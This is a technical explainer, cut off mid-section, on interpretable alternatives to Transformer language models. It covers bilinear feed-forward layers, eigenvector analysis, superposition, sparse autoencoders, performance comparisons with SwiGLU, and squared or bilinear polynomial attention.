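# Inherently interpretable neural architectures as competitors to Transformers in language modelling

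## What a Transformer computes and where its mathematics becomes hard to read

An inherently interpretable neural architecture is a network design that lets people understand how a model computes its output by reading its equations and trained weights. In language modelling, such designs compete with the Transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Transformers now underlie assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers choose a Transformer's equations, which fit on a page, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers in them, and nobody chooses what those numbers encode. Most interpretability researchers build tools to explain networks that are already trained. A smaller group changes the equations instead, and accepts that the new network may predict text less well.

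The equations that interpretable architectures change depend on where a Transformer becomes hard to read. More of the computation is readable than one might expect, so it helps to go through all of it.

### From a token to a prediction

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If each word is one token, a good model that receives "Please keep that in" gives "mind" a high probability.

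The model first looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, in a table with one row per vocabulary item. In the original Transformer these vectors had 512 numbers, and the model added a pattern of sines and cosines to mark each token's position. Most current models mark position inside the attention step instead, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026). Each position then has a running vector, called the residual stream. Two kinds of layer alternate, and each layer computes something from the running vectors and adds its result to them.

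Attention layers move information between positions. An attention layer multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. At the position of "in", it takes the dot product of that position's query with the keys of "Please", "keep", "that" and "in" itself. These four numbers are relevance scores. Softmax exponentiates them and divides by their total, which leaves positive weights that sum to one, and the layer's output is the sum of the four values under those weights. With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked as the rows of matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the formula is

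$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,$$

where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. The division keeps the scores from growing so large that softmax hardly responds to changes in them, which would stall training. A language model also sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, so that they get zero weight and the model cannot use the very text it has to predict. Each layer runs several of these computations side by side, called heads (the original had eight), and an output matrix turns their results back into vectors of full width. If one head gives "keep" a large weight, the vector at "in" afterwards contains information about "keep".

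The feed-forward layer, also called an MLP, transforms each position's vector $x$ on its own:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=\max(0,\;xW_1+b_1)\,W_2+b_2.$$

In the original model, $W_1$ turns the 512 entries into 2,048 hidden values, the layer's neurons. The function $\max(0,\cdot)$, called ReLU, replaces every negative value with zero, and $W_2$ maps the result back to 512 entries. Many current models use a gated version such as SwiGLU, which applies two linear maps to the input, passes one output through a smooth nonlinearity, and multiplies it by the other entry by entry.

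Layer normalisation between these steps rescales a vector by its own mean and spread to keep training stable. The original Transformer normalised after each addition to the residual stream, while later language models usually normalise the input of each layer.

After the last layer, an output matrix turns the vector at "in" into one score per vocabulary token, and a final softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of 0.5 for "mind" gives a loss of about 0.69, and 0.25 gives about 1.39. Training adjusts every weight to lower the average loss over a large body of text. Researchers usually compare new designs with Transformers by their average loss on text held back from training.

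### How much a reader can work out exactly

Because layers only ever add to the residual stream, the vector after $L$ pairs of layers is a plain sum. If normalisation is left aside,

$$h_L = h_0+\sum_{k=1}^{L}\big(\mathrm{Attn}_k+\mathrm{FFN}_k\big),$$

with $h_0$ the embedding and each further term the output of one layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues built a method on this fact in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). The output matrix of an early layer times the input matrix of a later one gives the strength of the direct connection between them, however many layers lie in between. A head also splits into two independent pieces. The query and key matrices together decide from which position it copies, and the value and output matrices together decide what it copies and how that changes the prediction.

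If we run a model that has only attention layers, record all its attention weights, and run it again with those weights held fixed, its output scores are a linear function of the input tokens. Linear functions are among the best-understood objects in mathematics.

For a model with a single attention layer, Elhage and colleagues multiplied out the weight matrices to get tables over the vocabulary. The tables can show, for example, that a head at the token "in" that attends to an earlier "keep" raises the score of "mind". They also reveal mistakes. A head stores which token it attends to separately from how it affects the output, so it cannot represent an arbitrary three-way relation between the earlier, current and next tokens. If one head raises the scores of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise those of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The researchers often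 found such errors in their models.

Having an exact formula is a real success, but even in the smallest model the formula is too large for a person to take in. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one expanded table has some 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compared their understanding of the model to understanding a giant linear regression, where there is "no longer any algorithmic mystery" but far too much for anyone to hold in mind.

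### Where the exact reading stops

Elhage and colleagues obtained these results by leaving out the feed-forward layers. Those layers hold two thirds of a standard Transformer's parameters, and the team had made much less progress in understanding them.

A layer with two inputs and two neurons illustrates the obstacle. The neurons compute $\max(0, x_1+x_2)$ and $\max(0, x_1-x_2)$, and the output is the first minus the second. For the input $(2,1)$ both neurons are on, and the layer computes $(x_1+x_2)-(x_1-x_2)=2x_2$, so $x_1$ has no effect. For the input $(1,2)$ the second neuron is off, and the layer computes $x_1+x_2$, in which $x_1$ matters as much as $x_2$. How strongly $x_1$ affects the output therefore depends on which neurons are on as well as on the weights. A layer with 2,048 neurons has $2^{2048}$ conceivable combinations of neurons that are on. Geometry rules most of them out,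 but far too many remain to list, and the next layer multiplies them again.

One can still write the whole network in linear algebra, but the resulting expression changes with the input. *TensorLens* (2026) replaces each activation function by multiplying the neuron's input by a factor, which for ReLU is one when the neuron is on and zero when it is off. Similar steps for attention and normalisation turn the entire Transformer into a chain of tensors, which are arrays of numbers with any number of indices. Because the factors depend on the input, one has to run the model on a text to get the tensor for that text. The tensor describes exactly what the model computed on that text, but doesn't establish what it will do on others.

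Softmax causes a similar difficulty in the attention layers. Before softmax, attention is simple because each relevance score is just a product of two linear maps. Softmax then makes each attention weight depend on all the scores. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the third score rises to 2, the weight on the first position drops to 0.42, although nothing about the first position has changed. Fixing the attention weights in advance avoids this problem but leaves unexplained why the head attends to those positions, which is what most needs explaining. Normalisation causes a milder difficulty. It amounts to a fixed linear adjustment times a single rescaling factor, so analysts usually leave it out of their equations, but that factor also changes from input to input.

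### Superposition

Even without these nonlinearities, a reader would still have to work out what the individual numbers inside the network represent. This is hard because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats and programming-language tokens. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. According to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), neurons in the first feed-forward layer of Transformer language models are often extremely polysemantic.

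The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions, where a feature is any property of the text that the network tracks. For example, three directions in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, $(1,0)$, $(-0.5,0.87)$ and $(-0.5,-0.87)$, can stand for "city name", "date" and "code". The network can check for a feature by taking the dot product of its current vector with that feature's direction and setting negative results to zero. If the text contains only a city name, the three dot products are $1$, $-0.5$ and $-0.5$, which become $1$, $0$ and $0$, so the network recovers all three features from two numbers without error. If a city name and a date occur together, both readings fall to $0.5$. Superposition therefore works best when features are rare and seldom coincide, which is true of most properties of text. It also makes the network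 harder to interpret, because the first coordinate changes with all three features and so has no single meaning.

Language models are under strong pressure to share dimensions in this way. Elhage and colleagues calculate that at layer 25 of a 50-layer Transformer, the residual stream has to carry the output of a hundred times as many neurons as it has dimensions.

Superposition remains a hypothesis about large models. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that polysemantic neurons do not prove it. They cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and co-workers in which polysemantic neurons arose even though the features did not outnumber the neurons. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) likewise distinguishes the two, treating superposition as one possible cause of polysemantic neurons. If neurons are ambiguous because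 the network lacks space, designers might help by adding room or strictly limiting connections, but these changes might not help if the ambiguity has other causes. Barez and colleagues take the hopeful view that ordinary architectures permit superposition and that a different architecture could limit it.

### Explaining a finished model or building a readable one

Researchers usually respond to both problems by analysing the network after training rather than changing its design. The best-known tool for superposition is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each internal vector of the first as a sum of a few dictionary entries. Many entries have a recognisable meaning where single neurons have none. But the sum only approximates the original vector, and the dictionary depends partly on chance. Barez and colleagues report that often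 fewer than half of the entries recur when researchers retrain the autoencoder with a different random seed.

Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, warn that a decomposition can reproduce a network's internal values almost perfectly while relying on shortcuts that the network does not use, and so describe a different algorithm. Researchers who explain models after the fact are therefore constantly concerned with faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what the model actually computes. Experiments that alter an internal part and measure the change in output give more reliable evidence, but they yield many small findings about particular behaviours, which are hard to assemble into an account of the whole model.

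Inherent interpretability, by contrast, comes from how the model is built and trained. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses a causal test, counting a design as intrinsic if its interpretable parts lie on the path that produces the output, so that changing them directly changes the model's predictions. A layer that transmits only a set of labelled concepts meets this test, but a sparse autoencoder attached to a finished model does not, because the model runs just as well without it. Some designs let other information bypass the labelled part through a side channel, to protect performance. Gao and colleagues still count these as intrinsic, though less faithful in structure, and the labels explain less as the model relies more on the side channel.

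The test shows whether a part lies on the path to the output, but not whether anyone can read it, since every neuron of an ordinary Transformer also lies on that path. Gao and colleagues concede that the field has no accepted measure of readability and that sparse structure does not guarantee clear meanings. Researchers also draw the line in different places. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) describes a spectrum with intrinsically interpretable models at one end, surface explanations of single predictions at the other, and the study of internal mechanisms in between.

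Gao and colleagues distinguish five design principles for intrinsically interpretable models: functional transparency (operations with a clear mathematical meaning), concept alignment (internal variables that match human concepts), representational decomposability (separate subspaces for separate factors), explicit modularization (distinct modules and a visible rule for choosing among them) and latent sparsity induction (training that leaves most connections or units inactive). These categories describe how a model is built and are less informative about how much easier it is to understand. For instance, latent sparsity covers both networks with almost all weights at zero and gated layers such as SwiGLU, which are standard in the large models that people find opaque.

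### Four things "transparent" can mean

A design can be called "transparent" in at least four different senses, so someone trying to understand a model does better to ask exactly what its design makes visible.

Mathematical transparency, the strongest form of interpretability, means that one can analyse a model's function exactly from its weights, without running it on any data. This is possible when a network consists only of sums and products, because it then computes a polynomial whose coefficients follow from the weights. One example is a feed-forward layer that multiplies two linear maps of its input and has no other nonlinearity. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) notes that a single three-index array describes such a layer completely. For networks made only of sums and products, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues prove that one can decide from the weights whether two of them compute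 the same function up to a positive scale factor. The answer holds for every possible input, including a rare trigger phrase that no test set contains. They write that no such comparison appears computationally practical for ordinary networks.

Other designers choose a quantity that each layer should reduce or increase, then derive the layer's equations as a step in that direction. The derivation explains why the layer has its form, but not what its matrices encode after training.

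Transparency can also mean that the parts are few or simple enough to read. If training forces more than 99 percent of the weights to zero, a person can trace the few connections into a neuron and perhaps draw the circuit behind one behaviour. The neurons in that circuit may still switch on and off depending on the input, as in the two-neuron example, so the diagram does not give one formula for all inputs.

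Finally, a prediction may be an exact sum of named contributions. The Backpack language model, which Hewitt and colleagues proposed in 2023, gives every word in its vocabulary several fixed "sense vectors" and outputs a weighted sum of the sense vectors of the words in the text. One can therefore calculate exactly how much each sense of each word added to the score of "mind". An ordinary Transformer comes close to this, since its final vector is a sum of layer outputs, but "the output of layer 17" identifies only a location in the network, while the Backpack's sense vectors have meanings. The Backpack's weights, however, depend on the whole text, and the sum does not explain how the model arrived at them.

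In practice, a model can have some of these properties without the others, and the Transformer's competitors mostly achieve one or two. Only exact analysis from the weights gives full mathematical transparency, because a model with any of the other three properties can still contain a function that can be known only by running it. A model that can be analysed exactly may still be hard to read. A polynomial with billions of coefficients is as hard to hold in mind as Elhage and colleagues' tables, and its algebra does not prevent several features from sharing one coordinate.

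## Replacing the feed-forward layer with a product of two linear maps

Elhage and colleagues could interpret attention-only models from their weights, but they had to leave out the feed-forward layers, whose neurons switch on and off depending on the input. A bilinear layer avoids this switching by applying two linear maps to its input and multiplying the results entry by entry, so a single formula covers every input. Most current language models already multiply the outputs of two maps in their feed-forward layers, so using bilinear layers instead is a relatively small change.

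### From SwiGLU to the bilinear layer

With vectors written as columns and constant terms left out, the original feed-forward layer computes

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=D\,\max(0,\,Lx),$$

where $L$ and $D$ correspond to the earlier $W_1$ and $W_2$. SwiGLU adds another input matrix, $R$:

$$\mathrm{SwiGLU}(x)=D\big(\mathrm{swish}(Lx)\odot Rx\big),\qquad \mathrm{swish}(a)=\frac{a}{1+e^{-a}}.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. $\mathrm{swish}(a)$ is close to zero when $a is strongly negative and close to $a$ when $a$ is large and positive, so $\mathrm{swish}(Lx)$ works as a soft gate on the entries of $Rx$. According to *Prox* (2026), SwiGLU is still the most widely adopted gated layer, and Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral all use it.

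The bilinear layer is what remains when the swish is removed:

$$\mathrm{Bilinear}(x)=D\,(Lx\odot Rx).$$

A bilinear layer is a SwiGLU layer with the swish parameter $\beta$ set to zero. The general swish function is $a$ times the sigmoid of $\beta a$, where the sigmoid is a smooth step from zero to one. Current models set $\beta=1$, and a large $\beta$ makes the function nearly identical to ReLU. At $\beta=0$ the sigmoid is always one half, so swish becomes $a/2$, as *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) points out. The matrix $D$ can absorb the factor of one half. Both layers have the same three matrices and the same number of parameters.

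The layer is older than the Transformer. In 2016, Dauphin and co-workers suggested omitting the gate's nonlinearity, an idea they credited to a 2007 paper on language models by Mnih and Hinton. In *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (2023), Sharkey argued for using the layer to make networks interpretable.

### Reading the function off a matrix

Take a layer with two inputs and one hidden value, where $L=(1,1)$, $R=(1,-1)$ and $D=1$. Its output is

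$$(x_1+x_2)(x_1-x_2)=x_1^2-x_2^2.$$

The formula here is the same for every input. For example, $(2,1)$ gives $3$ and $(1,2)$ gives $-3$. The two-neuron ReLU layer discussed earlier used the same two sums, but its formula depended on which neurons were on.

A layer of any size multiplies out in the same way. Output number $i$ is

$$y_i=\sum_{j,k}B_{ijk}\,x_jx_k,\qquad B_{ijk}=\sum_h D_{ih}L_{hj}R_{hk},$$

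where $h$ runs over the hidden values. The three-index tensor $B$ lists how much each product of two inputs adds to each output. Sharkey explains why this is easier to study than a ReLU layer. If three features are active at once, one can work out the effect of each pair separately and add up the results. In a ReLU layer the effect of one feature can depend on all the others together, because they jointly decide which neurons are on.

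The tensor itself can be enormous. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* considers a bilinear version of LLaMA-3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, and puts the tensor of a single layer at about 69 billion entries. Nobody has to write it out, since $D$, $L$ and $R$ already store it in compressed form. Usually one wants to know about a single direction $u$ in the output, for instance the direction that raises the score of "mind". The layer's output along $u$ is

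$$u^{\top}y=x^{\top}Qx,\qquad Q_{jk}=\sum_i u_iB_{ijk},$$

so an ordinary square matrix $Q$ now describes everything the layer does in that direction.

In the small example there is only one output, and $Q$ is the product of the column $L^{\top}$ and the row $R$:

$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix is slightly misleading. Its off-diagonal entries suggest that $x_1$ and $x_2$ interact, yet $x_1^2-x_2^2$ contains no such term. The entry $-1$ contributes $-x_1x_2$, the entry $1$ contributes $x_2x_1$, and the two cancel. The same happens in general. Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part, $\tfrac12(Q+Q^{\top})$, and an antisymmetric part, $\tfrac12(Q-Q^{\top})$. In the antisymmetric part, the entry in row $j$ and column $k$ is minus the entry in row $k$ and column $j$. Because the layer multiplies both by the same number, $x_jx_k$, their contributions cancel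 for every input. Analysts can therefore discard the antisymmetric part without changing the function. In the example this leaves

$$Q_{\mathrm{sym}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Symmetric matrices have a convenient property. One can always find perpendicular directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ of length one, the eigenvectors, and real numbers $\lambda_1,\lambda_2,\dots$, the eigenvalues, such that

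$$x^{\top}Qx=\sum_i\lambda_i\,(v_i^{\top}x)^2.$$

The eigenvector directions do not interact with each other. The layer projects the input onto each eigenvector, squares the result, multiplies it by the eigenvalue and adds up the terms. The example has eigenvalue $1$ with eigenvector $(1,0)$ and eigenvalue $-1$ with eigenvector $(0,1)$, so the first input can only raise the output and the second can only lower it. Their signs don't matter, and the output is zero whenever they have equal magnitude. These properties hold for all inputs and can be derived without running the layer.

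The eigenvalues also show which eigenvectors matter most. If one keeps only the $k$ eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value, the error for any input $x$ is at most $|\lambda_{k+1}|$ times the squared length of $x$. Simplifications in interpretability rarely come with such a worst-case bound.

Without constant terms the layer is purely quadratic, so doubling the input quadruples the output, and the layer cannot represent a linear relation. Adding constants to $Lx$ and $Rx$ can fix this. The analysis stays the same if one treats the constants as weights on an extra input that always equals one.

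### Image classifiers

An eigendecomposition is more useful if a trained layer has a few large eigenvalues rather than hundreds of similar ones, and if people can interpret the eigenvectors. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025), Pearce, Dooms and colleagues began with small image classifiers, where an eigenvector can be displayed as a picture. They trained networks with a linear embedding, one bilinear layer and a linear output on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). For each class, they set $u$ to the direction that raises its score and computed the eigenvectors.

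Only a small fraction of each digit's 512 eigenvalues were large. For the digit 5, the two most important positive eigenvectors showed the horizontal stroke at the top in slightly different positions, and the next two showed the bottom segment. Negative eigenvectors were harder to interpret but tended to show evidence against a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right. For clothing, the eigenvectors mostly picked out local edges, such as the gap between trouser legs. An earlier paper, *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), found that keeping ten eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by less than one percent. The most important eigenvectors were also similar when the researchers retrained the network from a different random start, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9 (1 means the same direction). This consistency compares well with that of sparse autoencoders.

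The algebra is exact for any bilinear layer, but the pictures were clear partly because of how the researchers trained the networks. In networks trained without added noise, the eigenvectors put large weights on pixels near the edge of the image, which are rarely in use. These artefacts showed that the networks had overfitted, meaning that they had learned accidents of their training images. Adding random noise to the training images removed most of the artefacts.

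Pearce and colleagues used the eigenvectors to attack the classifiers, which is a good test of whether the eigenvectors describe what the network does. Attackers usually find a misleading change to an image by running the network many times, but Pearce and colleagues calculated the change from the weights alone. Adding an eigenvector to an image could affect several classes, because eigenvectors of different digits overlap. They instead computed a mask that has a dot product of one with the chosen eigenvector and zero with the other leading eigenvectors in the set. Adding masks for the digit 3 to the images lowered accuracy much more than adding the same masks with their pixels shuffled, and the network mistook more images for a 3. For a network trained without noise, a mask confined to the outer edge of the image was enough to mislead it.

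Pearce and colleagues also tried a puzzle that Stephen Casper had set for interpretability methods. A network labels an image "true" if it closely resembles either a particular image of a 1 or that image's negative, and the solver has to discover this rule. Earlier solvers had combined several methods, with access to the data and a hint. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same labels and found one dominant eigenvector, which showed the hidden image. However, the puzzle suits the method unusually well, because a squared dot product is large both for a match and for an exact opposite, just as the rule requires. The method also could not solve the original puzzle, whose network was not bilinear.

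### Language models

In a single-layer language model, vocabulary token scores provide meaningful output directions, as the digit classes did. Pearce and colleagues trained such a model on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by language models. They examined the direction for "swim" after subtracting the average direction of nine other verbs, because the first eigenvectors had mostly reflected grammar common to all verbs. One positive eigenvector responded to stories about aquatic animals, and a negative one responded to water where nobody swims, such as rain, puddles and baths. The leading positive eigenvector responded to a less coherent mix of the phrase "love to" and putting on clothes, the latter presumably because "swim" is also the start of "swimsuit".

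The researchers could also see how the layer combines the current token with an earlier one that attention has copied. For one attention head, they listed the 100 combinations that most strongly predict a quotation mark. In 99 of them, a verb of speaking such as "say" or "shout" came before a comma or a colon.

In a deeper model, most layers write into the residual stream for later layers to use, and nobody knows in advance which directions those later layers respond to. Pearce and colleagues therefore used sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary of directions from a model's recorded activity. They trained one autoencoder on a layer's inputs and another on its outputs, then used the layer's weights to calculate how pairs of input directions produce each output direction.

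The main example comes from a six-layer model with 33 million parameters, again trained on TinyStories, which had bilinear feed-forward layers but otherwise followed the usual Transformer design. One layer had an output entry that raised the scores of words such as "good" and "safe" after a negation such as "not". The strongest interactions worked like a logical "and". Input entries that promote negative words had large positive interactions with entries for negation, but entries of the same kind interacted little with each other. So if the story so far points towards "bad" and the current word is "not", the layer pushes the prediction towards "good".

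Two eigenvectors are enough to build such an "and". If $n$ is the strength of the negation and $s$ the strength of the expectation of a negative word, then

$$ns=\tfrac14(n+s)^2-\tfrac14(n-s)^2.$$

The squares are equal and cancel if only one of them is present, but the first square is larger if both are. The formula needs one positive and one negative eigenvalue of the same size, and the trained layer's spectrum had two outliers, at 0.62 and −0.66. An approximation using only the two corresponding eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the entry's true activity, and 0.76 across just the cases where the entry was active.

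The researchers say they cherry-picked this circuit, so the example matters less than how common such simple structure is. They tested many output entries in three models, the largest with 335 million parameters, and again counted only cases where an entry was active. With one eigenvector, the average correlation was about 0.65, and with two, most entries had a correlation above 0.75. A few eigenvectors therefore capture much of what produces an entry, but a correlation of 0.75 leaves about 44 percent of the variation unexplained, which is too much for anyone who needs to know exactly when an entry becomes active.

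The results also depended heavily on the autoencoder. When Pearce and colleagues trained it for sixteen times as long, the average correlation from two eigenvectors rose from 0.17 to 0.59, although the autoencoder's reconstruction error hardly changed. The analysis still depends partly on data, which bilinear layers were supposed to make unnecessary. The calculated interactions are exact, but they connect dictionary entries that come from running the model on text and only approximate its internal vectors.

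### The cost in performance

Most of this work cites the comparison in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020). Shazeer trained Transformers to fill in missing stretches of text and changed only the feed-forward layer. Layers with two input matrices have more parameters, so he cut their hidden width by a third to keep size and computation equal. After 524,288 training steps, the loss on held-out text was 1.677 with ReLU, 1.648 with the bilinear layer and 1.636 with SwiGLU. Most of SwiGLU's improvement over ReLU therefore came from multiplying two maps, and the rest from swish. A sigmoid gate had a loss of 1.663, which was worse than the bilinear layer, where neither map has a nonlinearity. The ReLU, bilinear and SwiGLU layers ranked in the same order on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, with average scores of 72.8, 73.8 and 74.6.

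Shazeer offered no explanation for the success of gated layers and attributed it to "divine benevolence". Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood. Without a theory, nobody can predict how much performance a larger model will lose by using the bilinear layer. Sharkey knew of no test on a model larger than Shazeer's, whose size Sharkey put at about 120 million parameters.

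Later comparisons have mostly used even smaller models. Pearce and colleagues trained six-layer models with about 30 million parameters on TinyStories. With the same amount of data, SwiGLU did slightly better and needed six percent fewer passes through the data to match the bilinear model's final loss. With the same training time, the difference almost disappeared because the bilinear layer needs less computation per step, though the researchers note that more efficient code could change this. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (Abohwo and Mosen, 2025) compared four-layer models on the same kind of stories and also found only a small gap. The losses below come from different data and vocabularies, so they can be compared only within a row.

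| Comparison | Bilinear | SwiGLU | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shazeer, equal size and computation | 1.648 | 1.636 | 0.012 |
| Pearce and colleagues, equal data | 1.337 | 1.321 | 0.016 |
| Pearce and colleagues, equal time | 1.337 | 1.336 | 0.001 |
| Abohwo and Mosen, equal training settings | 1.9065 | 1.9042 | 0.0023 |

In *tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, Riggs (2026) likewise found the two layers "basically the same" at about 500 million parameters. The comparison was mainly about replacing attention.

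In large models, a difference of about one percent in loss can correspond to a substantial difference in training time. *Training nGPT* (2026) compared SwiGLU with a layer that squares the output of ReLU, in models of up to 30 billion parameters. SwiGLU's advantage grew with model size and reached one percent of the training loss, which the paper equates with making pretraining 20 to 25 percent faster. This shows that a gap between two feed-forward layers can widen with size. Squared ReLU is not a bilinear layer, so bilinear layers may not fall behind in the same way, but none of the bilinear comparisons uses large enough models to rule it out.

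#### Converting an existing model

Bilinear layers and SwiGLU differ only in $\beta$, so one can also convert a trained SwiGLU model by lowering $\beta$ to zero and continuing to train it. Pearce and colleagues did this with TinyLlama-1.1B, an open 1.1-billion-parameter model trained on three trillion tokens, and measured the loss on FineWeb, a collection of web text. The original model scored 2.559. After 105 million tokens of further training, the bilinear version scored 2.450, while the original model given the same training reached 2.294, so the bilinear version's improvement came from training on FineWeb, not from the conversion. With 500 million tokens, the bilinear version reached 2.354 and was still improving. In the later paper, a different schedule left a gap of about 0.05.

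A converted model therefore comes close to the original, with a fraction of the training, but doesn't match it. It may also be of limited use for understanding the original. Pearce and colleagues warn that conversion may alter the model's knowledge and circuits in unpredictable ways, and they recommend studying the bilinear version as a model in its own right. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) reports that models trained from the start with a gate that does not keep rising for large positive inputs reached nearly the same loss as SwiGLU models. But suppressing large positive gate values in already trained SwiGLU models harmed them considerably. It seems that models adapt to the gate they are trained with, so a bilinear model may reach a similar loss to a SwiGLU model while using its feed-forward layers differently.

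In image experiments by Abohwo and Mosen, the bilinear layer learned more slowly than SwiGLU and its final loss on MNIST was about twice as high, although both classified 97.8 percent of the digits correctly. As a compromise, they designed a gate that is nearly linear for small values and levels off for large ones. Its loss on TinyStories was 1.9020, the lowest of the five gates they tested. On images, the most important eigenvectors of a layer with this gate had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with those of a bilinear layer. However, the new layer is not quadratic, so the eigenvectors describe it only approximately, without the exactness that made the bilinear layer attractive.

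### Eigenvectors and concepts

Even in a true bilinear layer, the eigenvectors need not correspond to anything a person would recognise as a concept. They are always perpendicular to one another, whereas features in superposition are not. Consider again the three directions at 120 degrees that stood for "city name", "date" and "code", and suppose that a layer adds up the squares of the three dot products. The result is

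$$x_1^2+\big(-0.5x_1+0.87x_2\big)^2+\big(-0.5x_1-0.87x_2\big)^2\approx1.5\,(x_1^2+x_2^2).$$

The matrix has the eigenvalue 1.5 twice, so any two perpendicular directions can serve as its eigenvectors. The formula is correct, but it no longer shows the three features. Recovering them requires information from outside the matrix, such as which inputs actually occur.

Squaring causes another ambiguity, since an input and its exact opposite have the same effect. In the digit classifiers, a single eigenvector for the digit 1 covered strokes with two slants, one in its positive pixels and one in its negative pixels. The three images that most activated the leading eigenvector for 1 were all 4s, and Pearce and colleagues believe a negative eigenvector cancels this mistake. Understanding how a classifier recognises a digit therefore requires reading several eigenvectors together. The researchers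 expect more such mixing in language models, where each input contains only a few of very many possible features.

Eigenvectors have a better chance of being meaningful when the task consists of multiplication. In *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*, Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report that networks with multiplicative layers recovered the true algebraic structure of arithmetic with remainders, rotations in space and similar problems, while ReLU networks did not. They also show mathematically that if training pulls the layer's matrix directly towards a target matrix, and the two already share the same principal directions, then the strength of each component changes independently, so one could remove a component without disturbing the rest. Training on text does not obviously satisfy either assumption, and the researchers do not propose the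 bilinear layer as a universal replacement.

*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) replaces an autoencoder's dictionary of single directions with quadratic functions, which can describe curved sets of internal vectors. The geometry of these functions still follows from their weights, so the method keeps some of the mathematical advantages of a bilinear layer. However, like other autoencoders, it has to be trained on the model's activations.

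### One layer at a time

The eigenvectors explain how a single layer turns its input into its output, but in a language model that input depends on everything before the layer. For networks made only of bilinear layers, Pearce and colleagues worked backwards by treating each eigenvector of the last layer as an output direction for the layer below. With a width of 300, a two-layer network has 90,000 first-layer eigenvectors for every output, and each further layer multiplies the number by 300. Stacks of bilinear layers need other methods, which treat the whole network as one polynomial.

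Attention is a further obstacle. Sharkey extended Elhage and colleagues' equations to a one-layer Transformer with a bilinear feed-forward layer. The result is a sum of terms for three kinds of interaction: the current token with itself, the current token with a token copied by an attention head, and two copied tokens with each other. The model's weights determine the strength of every interaction exactly. But each copied token is also multiplied by its attention weight, and because of softmax, finding that weight still requires running the attention layer.

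## Replacing softmax attention with a polynomial

A Transformer with bilinear feed-forward layers is not a polynomial, because its attention layers use softmax. The exponential in softmax equals the infinite series $1+s+\tfrac12s^2+\tfrac16s^3+\dots$, so no polynomial matches it for every score $s$. Dividing by the sum of the exponentials is not a polynomial operation either. To analyse a whole model from its weights, researchers replace softmax with an operation that uses only addition and multiplication.

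### Squared and bilinear attention

The simplest replacement is to square each score and use the result as the attention weight. If $q_i$ is the query at the current position, and $k_j$ and $v_j$ are the key and value at position $j$, squared attention computes

$$y_i=\sum_{j\le i}(q_i^{\top}k_j)^2\,v_j.$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 4, 1 and 0. If the third score rises to 2, the weights become 4, 1 and 4. The weight on the first position stays the same, whereas softmax would have lowered it. You can therefore work out how strongly a head connects two positions without knowing what is at the others.

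Squaring also has an unwanted effect, since a score of −2 now counts as much as a score of 2. Bilinear attention is more flexible. It learns two separate sets of query and key matrices and multiplies the two scores:

$$y_i=\sum_{j\le i}(q_i^{\top}k_j)\,(q_i'^{\top}k_j')\,v_j.$$

One of a head's scores could be large when the earlier token is a verb, and the other when that token is close by, so that the weight is large only for nearby verbs. Scores of 2 and −1 give a weight of −2, so a head can also subtract a value, which is impossible with softmax. Squared attention is the special case in which the two sets of matrices are equal.

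The queries, keys and values are all linear in the vectors of the residual stream. Each term of the sum multiplies five of them, two from the current position ($q_i$ and $q_i'$) and three from the earlier one ($k_j$, $k_j'$ and $v_j$), so the layer is a polynomial of degree 5, as Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues point out. Just deleting softmax and using the raw score as the weight would give degree 3, according to *On the Expressivity of Selective State-Space Layers* (Cohen-Karlik, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025). Marking positions doesn't change the degree, because the usual method rotates queries and keys by angles that depend only on position, which is linear. Hiding later tokens doesn't change it either, because the model gives them a weight of zero.

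A tensor transformer combines these attention layers with bilinear feed-forward layers. One attention layer followed by one feed-forward layer has degree 10, and each further pair multiplies the degree by 10.

### Changing the order of multiplication

Softmax attention compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. Polynomial attention can avoid this, because a product of two dot products is itself a dot product of two longer vectors:

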